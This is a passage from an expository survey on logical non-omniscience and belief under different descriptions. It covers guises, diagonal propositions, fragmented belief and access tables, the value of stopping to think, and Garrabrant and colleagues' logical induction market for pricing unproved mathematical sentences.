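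A different problem arises from the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that we should match our credences to the objective chances we know about. Mahtani thinks that chances, unlike credences, don't depend on which name we use. Suppose the toss of a fair coin will decide whether Ann or Bob wins a prize, and we introduce the name "Lucky" for whoever will in fact win. Lucky is either Ann or Bob, and each has a chance of 1/2, so it seems that, by the principle, our credence that Lucky will win should be 1/2. But we can be certain that Lucky will win because of how we introduced the name.

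Mahtani therefore proposes that we defer to the chances conditional on everything we can know a priori. Richard Bradley suggests in the 2024 symposium on the book in *Economics and Philosophy* that chances should include such knowledge anyway, and so need no amendment. Mahtani replies that chances with this knowledge would be omniscient:

1. If P is true, then "actually P" is necessary, because it says of every world that P is true in this one.
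2. Whatever is necessary has a chance of 1.
3. We know a priori that P is true if and only if "actually P" is true.
4. So if P is true, its chance given what we know a priori is 1, even if P is about a coin that nobody has tossed yet.

According to Mahtani, Bradley has to reject step 2, which would break a standard link between chance and possibility. But the argument also makes Mahtani's own principle much less useful, because these chances are all 0 or 1, and someone betting on a fair coin wants to be told 1/2.

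### Diagonal propositions

Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, proposes keeping possible worlds but using a method from Stalnaker to change which set of them goes with a sentence. At a flea market, Fusco points to a picture of the actor Alec Baldwin impersonating Donald Trump and says "He makes me smile". An uncle thinks the picture shows Trump, whom he thinks Fusco admires, so he believes the remark. A cousin recognises Baldwin and believes it too. A grandfather thinks the picture shows an aviation pioneer and doesn't believe it. Each of them assigns a different proposition to the sentence. The diagonal proposition is the set of worlds in which the sentence, as spoken in that world, is true. It contains the worlds the uncle and the cousin think they are in, but not the one the grandfather thinks he is in. A bystander who trusts Fusco but doesn't know who is in the picture can therefore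 rule out the grandfather's world and keep the other two.

Fusco takes diagonal propositions to be the objects of credence and of learning, and extends the idea to value. Fusco tests this on a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. You hold one of them and call the amount inside M. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain 2M or M/2, which would give switching an expected value of 0.5 × 2M + 0.5 × M/2 = 1.25M and make it better to switch whichever envelope you hold. The mistake is to treat M as one amount throughout. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, M is $10 when the other contains 2M and $20 when it contains M/2. Fusco evaluates "I get the envelope I actually have" separately in each case, as the diagonal method requires, and both sticking and switching then have an expected value of $15. Mahtani instead bans decision tables that describe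 an outcome by an expression whose expected value varies from state to state. Fusco thinks a similar ban suggested by Terence Horgan is too restrictive, because it would also stop people who have lost track of the date from thinking about "today".

Mahtani objects that the people in these examples aren't ignorant about language. Tom knows that "George Orwell" refers to a famous author and that "Eric Blair" refers to a customer in his café. Likewise, you know which envelope "the envelope I actually have" refers to, since it is in your hand. Stalnaker's explanation of mathematical ignorance faced the same objection, but the objection is weaker here because Tom doesn't know that the two names refer to one man. In some worlds open for him, they refer to two. Diagonal propositions can represent this ignorance without assuming that he is thinking about words.

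In his contribution to the symposium, Christian List replaces possible worlds with sets of sentences. He calls a set tenable for an agent if, for instance, the agent can't show that it is inconsistent. His worlds are the tenable sets that are complete, meaning that they contain, for each sentence, either it or its negation. Credences can then obey the usual laws of probability, and Tom can have a world in which Orwell is a writer and Blair isn't. List also hopes to accommodate someone who accepts the Peano axioms but doubts a complicated theorem. Mahtani doubts that this will work, because List requires that every tenable set can be extended to a complete one. As in Bjerring's result about impossible worlds, a complete set that contains the axioms and the theorem's negation will break a simple rule somewhere, and the agent may well notice. List's method therefore seems much better suited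 to names than to theorems.

### What people's judgements depend on

Experiments show that people's judgements of probability depend on descriptions even when no identity is hidden from them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, rather than events. Each hypothesis A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

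P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If "B or C" spells out what A covers, the theory allows s(A) to be smaller than s(B) + s(C). In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students what had caused a recent death in the United States. Some students gave "a natural cause" an average probability of 58 per cent. Others judged a more detailed list and gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent. A list may remind people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, or make those possibilities more vivid.

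This supports the view that a psychologist should attach credences to descriptions, but not premise 1 of Chalmers's argument, because that premise is about rational people. The students all know that cancer is a natural cause of death, whereas Utterson has no way to tell that Hyde is Jekyll.

Economists have also modelled people who understand two things separately but miss a connection between them. In *Correlation Misperception in Choice* (2017), Andrew Ellis and Michele Piccione describe an investor who chooses combinations of assets but may be wrong about how their returns are related. For example, suppose one asset pays $100 if tomorrow's highest temperature is below 30 degrees Celsius, and another pays $100 if it is at least 86 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so exactly one of the assets will pay, and the pair is certain to pay $100. An investor who thinks each asset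 has an even chance of paying, independently of the other, expects the pair to pay nothing with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and $200 with probability 1/4. If she dislikes risk, she may prefer $98 in cash, although the pair is certain to pay $2 more.

Her mistake resembles Chip's when he bought tickets on both "107" and "not prime", since she puts half of her probability on outcomes that can't occur. But Ellis and Piccione base these outcomes on her choices rather than picking them to fit a story about her. They state conditions on those choices and prove that she meets them exactly when she maximises expected utility with some beliefs, possibly mistaken, about how the returns are related. The prices she is willing to pay for each asset alone and for the pair are therefore evidence of whether she has noticed that both depend on the same temperature.

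## How should an agent with divided information act, and when should it stop to think?

People who miss logical connections still have to make decisions, and standard decision theory handles their choices badly. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty left the answer on a note nearby. He should obviously look at it. But the standard theory represents his beliefs by a probability function that gives every logical truth probability 1. It therefore implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and that looking at the note would be a waste of effort.

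One could instead give Watson a single credence function that breaks the laws of probability. Elga and Rayo point out that the theorist must then decide which sentences to use to describe an agent's options and evidence. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, this option may have a higher expected utility under one description than under the other. Similarly, learning "sunny and windy" could change her credences differently from learning "windy and sunny". Elga and Rayo don't think these problems are insoluble, but they prefer to give each agent several coherent credence functions.

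### More than one map

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and to Stalnaker. In 1982 Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. He said that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction, another included the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel, but no fragment had all three beliefs. Stalnaker similarly held that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what they do in some situations.

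Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, objects to the seemingly simpler option of giving Lewis one inconsistent set of beliefs. He argues that Lewis never acted like someone who thinks Princeton is geometrically impossible, and that it is hard to say how such a person would act. We can imagine that Lewis pointed across Nassau Street when asked there which way was north, and along the tracks when asked on the train. Each answer makes sense given a consistent map of the town. A theory has to say when he uses each map, as well as which maps he has, because another person could have the same two maps and use each where Lewis used the other.

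Elga and Rayo record this in an access table. Each row pairs a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which the agent has to choose, with a coherent probability function over sets of possible worlds. Their main example is a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter English word ending in "MT". One solver writes "DREAMT", while another scratches his head and leaves the squares blank, although he can spell "dreamt" and uses it in essays. Part of his access table looks like this:

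| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|
| Working on the clue, with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the clue, without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

Under the fragmented choice rule, an agent in choice condition c should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to P_c, the probability function in the table's row for c. If the table has only one row, this is the standard expected utility rule.

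The solver would say at once that "dreamt" is a word if somebody asked him, so the low credence in the table doesn't mean that he doubts it. Elga and Rayo therefore don't identify beliefs with rows. They say we should ascribe a set of beliefs and desires to someone if it predicts roughly the same behaviour as the person's access table. The table also differs from the sets of credence functions that some Bayesians use for people with too little evidence to form precise credences. Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented justification*, finds the two kinds of model strikingly similar in form. But fragments differ because the agent's circumstances differ, for example in what information is accessible or what the agent is trying to do.

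### What a competent agent has to notice

Each row is coherent, but Watson can still be unsure whether a complicated tautology is true. Elga and Rayo explain this with Stalnaker's idea that people can be ignorant of what sentences express. In some possible worlds, people use "and", "or" and "not" in ways that don't fit the usual truth tables. Watson can doubt the tautology if a row gives some probability to such worlds.

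Without any restriction, he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo rule this out by requiring the connectives to behave normally for the sentences the agent is attending to, which they call salient. If A and B are salient, then in every world the agent takes seriously:

- "not A" is true exactly when A is not;
- "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of them is;
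- "A and B" is true exactly when both are.

Suppose Watson is attending to "It is sunny" and to "It is windy and raining", but treats the second sentence as a unit. He can't be more confident of "It is sunny, and it is windy and raining" than of "It is windy and raining". But he can be more confident of "It is windy and raining" than of "It is raining", because he isn't attending to "It is raining" separately. The two entailments can therefore hold in different rows, and he doesn't have to respect the whole chain at once. Elga and Rayo admit that the example is artificial, but compare it to looking at a forest without attending to each tree.

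They apply the same idea to Frege, who understood the logical system he had invented but didn't realise it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. On their account, every obvious consequence of his axioms was available to him in some condition. Russell's letter drew his attention to one explicitly self-contradictory instance of an axiom.

Elga and Rayo prove that their requirement amounts to some familiar laws of probability, restricted to salient sentences. For example, if A and B are salient in condition c, then

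P_c(A or B) = P_c(A) + P_c(B) − P_c(A and B).

Dogramaci showed that even this requirement is demanding. Suppose a poker player waiting for a card from a shuffled pack has credence 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. The formula requires her credence that it will be an ace or a heart to be exactly 16/52. If she hasn't done the sum and thinks the probability is about a quarter, few people would call her irrational.

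Elga and Rayo reply that their definition of "obvious" belongs to a simplified model. They say a realistic definition would fit the agent's abilities, and they expect it to be too messy for a short mathematical statement. This is reasonable, but it means the precise requirement doesn't describe ordinary competence. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, Egan (2021) adds that everyone Egan knows would fail both the new test and the old one, and suggests that we may need a measure of how well people do instead of a pass mark.

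### Watson's bet

Moriarty's next plan is to have an associate offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction. Its left half is true exactly when S is, because "S and not W" can't be true unless S is. For the same reason, "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. So the whole sentence says that S and W are both true and that they are not both true.

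Watson doesn't see this at first. Elga and Rayo show that he can be unsure and still meet their requirement. In their model, a separate coin toss decides whether each sentence, simple or compound, is true. They then adjust each row for whatever is obvious in its condition. If Watson is attending to n sentences that leave out at least one part of Moriarty's sentence, his credence that the whole sentence is true is at least 1/2ⁿ, or 1/8 for three sentences.

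Instead of answering at once, Watson starts to think. In the model, a step of thought brings him into a new choice condition in which different sentences are salient. Every row of his table then conditionalises on what is obvious there, so he keeps each result when he moves on. Elga and Rayo describe the first two steps, and he can complete the argument like this:

1. He attends to "S" and "not W", and sees that "S and not W" is true exactly when both are.
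2. He attends to "S and not W" and "S", and sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is.
3. He attends to "S" and "W", and sees that "W and S" and "S and W" are each true exactly when both S and W are.
4. He attends to "W and S", and sees that "not (W and S)" is true exactly when S and W are not both true.
5. He attends to "S and W" and "W", and sees that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is.
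6. He attends to the results of steps 4 and 5, and sees that the right half of the sentence is true exactly when W is true and S is not.
7. He attends to the two halves together. The left half requires S to be true and the right half requires it not to be, so no world makes the whole sentence true.

Every row now gives the sentence probability 0, and Watson turns down the bet.

Egan questions why every row has to change. To explain why Watson refuses the bet, we need only assume that he has the result while he is deciding. It is a much stronger assumption that he also has it in every other situation where it might matter. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a more general model would probably leave some rows unchanged, and that they assumed perfect memory for simplicity. A better model would let Watson work out the answer today but miss the same contradiction next month, when somebody shows it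 to him in a different setting.

### What is thinking worth?

Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an option like accepting or refusing the bet, so the fragmented choice rule applies to it too. They don't say how confident Watson is at first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that his credence in the sentence is 0.2, that he cares only about the money, and that he is sure he can find the answer if he thinks. His options then have these expected values:

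| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 0 | £0 |
| Buy at once | 0.2 × £100 − £5 | £15 |
| Think, then buy only if the sentence is true | 0.2 × £95 + 0.8 × £0 | £19 |

Thinking is therefore worth up to £4 to him, which is the £5 stake multiplied by the 0.8 probability that thinking will save it. If he would pay more than £4 to avoid the effort, he should buy the losing bet without thinking. If he expects only an even chance of finishing in time, and would buy if he didn't finish, thinking is worth only £2. A logically omniscient agent would give the sentence probability 0 from the start, so thinking would be worth nothing to that agent. The standard theory therefore can't explain why Watson should stop to think.

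The rule also applies to what he thinks about. Halfway through the argument, Watson could turn to a part of the sentence he hasn't examined, go over an earlier part again, or enjoy a childhood memory. He should turn to the unexamined part if he thinks only that option is likely to teach him something and he values the money enough. This assumes he can judge how useful his thoughts will be several steps ahead. Learning how "S and not W" works probably wouldn't change his decision by itself, so if he counted only the benefit of the next step, he might never begin.

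Deciding whether to think takes effort too. If Watson has to weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, it seems he should first decide whether weighing them is worth the trouble, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman named a 1991 paper after this regress, "How to Decide How to Decide How to ...". Elga and Rayo reply in part that the theorist, not Watson, draws up the access table and calculates the expected utilities. Watson's choice is rational if the calculation supports it, whether or not he does the calculation himself. Sometimes he couldn't, because he would have to consider the value of attending to a sentence that he isn't yet attending to.

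That stops the regress from making rational choice impossible, but it doesn't help Watson to choose. Elga and Rayo concede that at some point a person has to pick an option without weighing the drawbacks of picking it, and that the problem needs more work. On their theory, another minute's thought can be worth £2 to Watson, but the theory gives no way for someone with little time to find that out.

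### Forgetting what matters

Someone can satisfy the rule and still be seriously at fault, because the rule assesses their choice by the information they use. Egan imagines working on a set of comments after promising to collect the children from school. If the promise doesn't come to mind, working may well maximise expected utility relative to the active row, but the promise ought to have come to mind. In a milder example from Egan's chapter, the power fails while someone is watching television, and they go upstairs to check email on a computer that runs off the same supply. They feel foolish when the computer doesn't start, because they knew that it needed electricity.

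Allowing people to stop and think solves only part of this problem. A parent who has a vague feeling of having forgotten something may have good reason to stop and check. But if the active row gives almost no probability to having forgotten anything, then under the rule the parent should carry on working. The theory therefore needs separate norms for which information people should bring to a decision. Pillin looks for norms of this general kind and argues that it can be rational to keep inconsistent conclusions apart. For example, a climate scientist may have good evidence for each of several claims that can't all be true. Such norms would have to treat the scientist differently from the parent, who gains nothing by keeping the promise separate from the rest of the day's plans.

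Values may be fragmented too. Someone eating a cake may be thinking only about how good it tastes, although they also care about their health. Elga and Rayo suggest giving each row its own value function as well as its own probability function. Such a table could represent the person's choice, but again it wouldn't show that they had used the wrong values.

### Do the tables explain behaviour?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only restates what people do. The theory seems to offer a law that someone who believes P will act as if P is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But according to Norby, for a fragment to be active is just for it to guide the person's behaviour, so the law amounts to the claim that people act as if P is true when they act as if P is true.

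One could make the law informative by adding the real conditions under which people remember things. Psychologists have found, for example, that recall depends on how recently someone last remembered a fact and whether there is a cue. You might be unable to name the capital of Oregon until you see the letters "Sal". But Norby thinks these findings alone would then provide the whole explanation, and that they don't support a division into fragments. A picture of an octopus may remind people of what they know about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, even though the same memory system stores both.

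Defenders of the theory could weaken it to say that, in some circumstances, people who believe P act as if P is true. Norby objects that this doesn't distinguish believing P from merely going along with it. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, you may talk about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep the conversation going, although you know that the tooth isn't gold.

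Elga and Rayo's fullest reply to this kind of objection is in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). They agree that a table would explain nothing if its conditions were too narrow. They say the conditions should be fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. In one example, a witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups, but helps a police artist to draw a fat man without a beard. A table with one row for recognising faces and another for describing them covers all of this behaviour. It also distinguishes her from a witness who does the reverse, whereas the description "confused about whether he had a beard" fits both.

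Elga and Rayo also argue that any theory will need something like these conditions. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If you ask him where Beatrice Ogden lives, he answers immediately, but if you ask who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say simply that he believes she lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't believe it, that he can answer neither. Even if we say that he has a memory that becomes a belief when somebody asks the right question, we still have to say which questions have this effect. They think that guises, too, serve to specify conditions of access.

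On their view, a person believes something only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we normally associate with that belief. Someone who goes along with a friend's description but knows that the tooth isn't gold won't tell the police that it is, so a few polite remarks don't amount to a belief. This answers Norby's example, but leaves "enough" vague.

The reply to the main objection only partly succeeds. The witness's table is more than a list of what she has done, because it predicts what she will do at the next line-up. But we had to watch her before we knew that recognising and describing faces belonged in separate rows. Elga and Rayo deliberately say nothing about the mechanisms that give people access to information, so that one theory can cover creatures with very different minds. As a result, we can't use the theory to decide where to divide the rows until we have seen how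 a person behaves. Egan, who favours fragmentation, agrees that the view needs further constraints, since with enough freedom we could fit a table to any pattern of behaviour.

### Limits inside a fragment

Schwarz objects that fragmentation is too crude even when we know what the fragments are. People can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail when they have to combine seven or eight, like the poor chess player who allows mate in two.

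An access table can represent such a person if no row contains all the facts. Suppose a conclusion depends on eight facts, and the player can use any three of them together. We could give him a row for each of the 56 sets of three, but the table wouldn't explain why he can't manage four. Elga and Rayo mention a possible explanation from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that people need a small short-term memory they can search quickly, because searching everything they know would take too long. If only a few sentences can be salient at once, people have to reason in small steps, as Watson does, and may run out of time. But this explanation comes from the study of memory, and the table only records its effects. Schwarz thinks the problem is more general. People store information in many formats, and may fail to find what they need or to convert it into a usable form.

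*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes explaining all such failures by how a mind or machine processes its representations. Stalnaker's machine for adding numbers shows how this differs from fragmentation. After an engineer adds a third component, the machine reports only whether the sum of its two inputs is odd or even. One component still registers whether the first number is even, but the machine gives the same answer for two even numbers as for two odd ones. No fragment contains the information about the first number, because the machine can't act on it in any condition, but the way the parts are connected explains why it can't.

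The paper also uses Lewis's own example against him. One of his fragments is a set of possible worlds in which Nassau Street runs east–west and the railway is parallel to it. In all of these worlds, the railway doesn't run north–south. So there should be some situation in which Lewis acts on that conclusion, for example by denying that the railway runs north–south, but he may never have drawn the conclusion. This is Bjerring and Tang's objection again, in a case that involves no logic or mathematics.

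A defender could say that any question about the railway puts Lewis into a different choice condition, where he uses his other map. That would fit his behaviour, but it would mean adding a new condition whenever a row implies something he wouldn't say, which is what Norby objects to.

The processing account avoids these false predictions because it doesn't assume that people have drawn every conclusion from the information in a fragment. We can stipulate how an invented machine works and how much time it has, but for people, as the paper acknowledges, we need evidence about what resources they have and how much of them each step of reasoning uses. *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets, 2019), which the paper cites, models some rules of inference as using more resources than others, because experiments suggest that some are harder to apply.

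The two approaches are partly compatible, since an access table lists what information a person can use and when, and an account of processing explains why. They conflict over whether each row of the table has to be coherent. If it doesn't, Lewis can have a map without having drawn every conclusion from it, but the fragmented choice rule no longer has the coherent probabilities it uses to calculate expected utility. A processing account would need another way to determine what Watson should do about the bet and whether he should think about it first.

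## How can a computer assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved?

Suppose we know exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will print next. The output may depend on a coin toss that we didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, which we haven't calculated. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this contrast in *Logical Induction* to separate empirical uncertainty, which we can remove only by observing something, from logical uncertainty, which we can remove just by thinking.

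Probability theory has rules for uncertainty about the coin, but it requires certainty about the digit from the start. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950. An access table can record that Watson has credence 0.2 in a complicated sentence, but he can't use it to judge whether 0.2 is sensible. A computer that has to assign a probability to every arithmetical sentence needs a way to choose those probabilities.

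### Coherence within limits

Hacking's 1967 rule requires people to respect only the entailments they know about, so Chip may keep his credences of 0.9 in "107" and 0.4 in "not prime" until he finishes his divisions. Suppose he has tried 2, 3 and 5 and wonders how likely 107 is to be prime. Of the numbers from 100 to 199, 28 are not divisible by any of these, and 21 of those 28 are prime, so 0.75 looks reasonable. Hacking's rule allows 0.75, but it also allows 0.01. Pettigrew builds on Hacking's idea and adds an account of how credences should change when someone learns a logical fact, but he takes the starting credences as given.

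In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If Einstein was already certain of the oddity, conditionalising on it could not change his credence in anything. Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory implied the oddity. To represent this discovery, a model must assign the implication, which is a logical fact, a credence below 1 beforehand.

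Garber's method is to treat "h implies e" as a simple sentence with no internal structure, so that the laws of probability allow it any credence. One extra condition gives the sentence some of its meaning: anyone who is certain of A, and certain that A implies B, must be certain of B. In Garber's numerical example, the scientist already knows e and has these credences:

| | h is true | h is false |
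|---|---|---|
| h implies e | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h doesn't imply e | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in h is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist learns that h implies e, only the top row remains, and the credence in h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

But we could also put 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 in both cells of the bottom row. The credence in h would still start at 0.4 and Garber's condition would still hold, but the same discovery would lower the credence to 0.25. Garber proves that suitable numbers exist but does not show that a scientist ought to have them. He compares the theory to a hand-held calculator used on one problem at a time, in contrast to a scientific robot that has a language for everything. The calculator is a fair picture of how scientists use probability, but a computer that has to deal with every arithmetical sentence is much more like the robot.

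In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed limiting both the sentences and the proofs. On this approach, known as local coherence, credences have to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences, and only with respect to proofs that use no sentences outside it. If Chip's set contains "The code is 107" and "The code is prime" but nothing about division, no proof within the set connects the two, so he may be sure of one and unsure of the other. If we add the sentences about division by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the set contains the proof and his credences have to respect it. The chain argument therefore applies only to chains within the set. But the approach doesn't determine which set Chip should use, and like the other two, it gives him no reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.01.

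### Sentences as shares

Logical induction supplies such a reason by treating credences as prices in a market. Garrabrant and colleagues build the definition from these parts:

- **Prices.** On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, a program gives every sentence φ of a formal language a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 dollar. At that price anyone can buy or sell shares in φ, which are worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
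- **A deductive process.** Another program releases a finite list of theorems, Dₙ, which grows over time. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- **Worlds.** A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. On day n the open worlds are those that make everything in Dₙ true and treat "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way. Many of them are mathematically impossible, but the theorems released so far don't exclude them.
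- **Traders.** A trader is a procedure that produces, for each day, a rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices up to that day. The rule must be continuous, so that a very small change in prices makes only a small change in the order. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write down the rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
- **Exploitation.** On each day we work out what the trader's cash and shares are worth in every open world. A trader exploits the prices if these values rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed level.

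A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a trader buys one share in φ for 40 cents. While φ is undecided, the trader gains 60 cents in some open worlds and loses 40 cents in others. When the deductive process releases φ, only the gain remains. That single gain doesn't count as exploitation, which requires winnings that can grow without limit while the trader risks only a fixed amount.

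The betting argument for the laws of probability requires an agent to be safe from every sure loss. Logical induction weakens this requirement, so that the agent has to be safe only from betting strategies that a program can produce efficiently and repeat forever.

The continuity requirement deals with sentences that refer to their own prices. Take the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth $1. Otherwise, it is false and they are worth nothing. A trader who could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price would profit whatever the price was. A continuous trader can't do this, because between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Given a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices for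 them approach 50 cents.

### Why such prices exist

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is a program that computes a logical inductor. The construction works like this:

1. Take one trader and one sentence. If the trader would still buy at a price of $1, set the price at $1, where no buyer can gain. If it would still sell at a price of 0, set the price at 0, where no seller can gain. Otherwise, continuity guarantees a price at which it makes no trade. With many sentences, a fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist for all of them at once.
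2. The program uses only fractions, so it may have to settle for prices that are nearly right. It chooses them closely enough that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.
3. Now list all the efficient traders and combine them into one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day. It copies each trader on a small enough scale that its total risk is limited. It also caps each trader's losses, because otherwise one trader's losses could cancel out another's winnings.
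4. Each day, set prices against the supertrader as in steps 1 and 2. If some efficient trader exploited these prices, the supertrader would receive a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit, while its losses from all the other traders would be limited. But it can't gain more than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

### From inexploitable prices to good predictions

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, gaining 20 cents each time. The limit prices also obey the laws of probability. If φ implies ψ, the limit price of φ is no higher than that of ψ. The limit price is 1 for theorems, 0 for their negations, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the theory can neither prove nor disprove.

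Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that it isn't hard to give every theorem a limit price of 1. A program could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 when a proof is found. They are more interested in results about prices before a proof is found.

Their main result of this kind is that if a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't release φₙ until much later. Suppose infinitely many of these prices were below 90 cents. A trader could buy a share in one such sentence, wait for its proof, make at least 10 cents, and then repeat this with another. The trader would never have more than 90 cents at risk, and its profit would grow without limit.

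The proofs can be arbitrarily long. In slides also called *Logical Induction*, Critch, another member of the team, gives the example of a sentence G(n) that says "There is no proof of G(n) in f(n) characters or fewer", where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. If the theory is consistent, the shortest proof of G(n) has more than f(n) characters, but the sentence itself takes hardly any time to write down. The price of G(n) on day n still approaches $1. Critch compares the prices to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's beliefs about the theorems that Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him without proofs. Hardy could check the theorems only slowly, but he could learn from the ones he had checked to trust the rest.

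Other sentences follow no pattern that an efficient program can find. Let the sentence for day n be "The digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7." Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient program can pick out days on which a 7 is more or less likely than usual. (The positions have to grow quickly because a program can calculate the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n.) The price of the sentence for day n then approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share a day, pay out $1 on about one share in ten, and gain 5 cents a share on average. Similarly, anyone who gave credence 0.01 to the primality of every number like 107 would steadily lose bets to someone who had counted the primes.

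The price of 10 cents is temporary. The deductive process will eventually settle each digit, and the price of each sentence about it will then go to $0 or $1. Well before that, the prices of the ten sentences that give the digit as 0 through 9 come to total about $1. If they totaled $1.20, a trader could sell one share in each, collect $1.20 and later pay out exactly $1. In its announcement of the result, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the team worked, describes this as learning to respect logical relationships between sentences, often long before anyone could prove the sentences themselves.

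A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own future prices. Today's price for φₙ comes to match its expected price on some later day, calculated from today's prices. This match doesn't ensure that the later price is a good guide to whether φₙ is true. Suppose the price of φ is 50 cents, and today's prices imply that the later price will be 0 if φ is true and $1 if φ is false. The expected later price is also 50 cents, but the later price would be a very bad guide to φ. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, which is roughly that today's price for φₙ, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least p.

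The exceptions are sentences such as "My later price will be below p", because learning that the later price is above p shows that the sentence is false. The theorem allows for them by making the information about later prices slightly imprecise. Formal proof systems can't have the corresponding property. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that can express enough arithmetic can prove, for every sentence, that if the system proves the sentence, then the sentence is true.

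### Two wordings, two prices

A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences, so it can give one proposition two prices when two sentences express it. The sentence plays the role that a guise plays in Salmon's account of belief. The inductor prices even "φ" and "not not φ" separately, and only trading brings their prices together.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares these two prices each day. If they differ by d, it buys d shares in the cheaper sentence and sells d shares in the dearer one. Suppose that φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 55 cents, so that d is 0.15:

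| Trade | Cash now | Value later if φ is true | Value later if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.15 shares in φ | −6.00 cents | +15 cents | 0 |
| Sell 0.15 shares in "not not φ" | +8.25 cents | −15 cents | 0 |
| Total | +2.25 cents | 0 | 0 |

The shares cancel in every open world, so the trader keeps 2.25 cents whether φ is true or false. In general it gains d². If it does this every day with a new sentence, its total profit is d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …. In a logical inductor this sum can't grow without limit, so the differences must shrink towards zero. If the total never exceeded $9, there could be at most 400 days with a difference of 15 cents or more.

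That example is easy because every open world treats "not not" correctly from the start. Other equivalences need a proof. Let Aₙ say that the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7, and let Bₙ say that the same digit is the fourth prime. Suppose Aₙ costs 10 cents and Bₙ costs 25 cents.

1. The trader buys one share in Aₙ, sells one in Bₙ, and is left with 15 cents in cash.
2. Until the deductive process shows that the two are equivalent, there may be an open world in which Aₙ is false and Bₙ is true. In that world the trader owes $1 and is 85 cents down.
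3. Once the process has shown that they are equivalent, the shares cancel out and the 15 cents are safe. Nobody needs to know the digit.
4. The trader then looks for another pair with a difference of at least 15 cents. Since it waits for each proof before it trades again, it is never more than 85 cents down.
5. If there were infinitely many such pairs, its profit would grow without limit. So from some day on, every difference is below 15 cents.

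The same argument works for a difference of 1 cent or less, so the difference between the two prices on day n approaches zero as n grows. (To satisfy continuity, the trader has to increase its order gradually as the difference approaches 15 cents, but the argument is essentially the same.) The argument requires only that a program can write down the pairs efficiently and that the deductive process eventually proves each equivalence.

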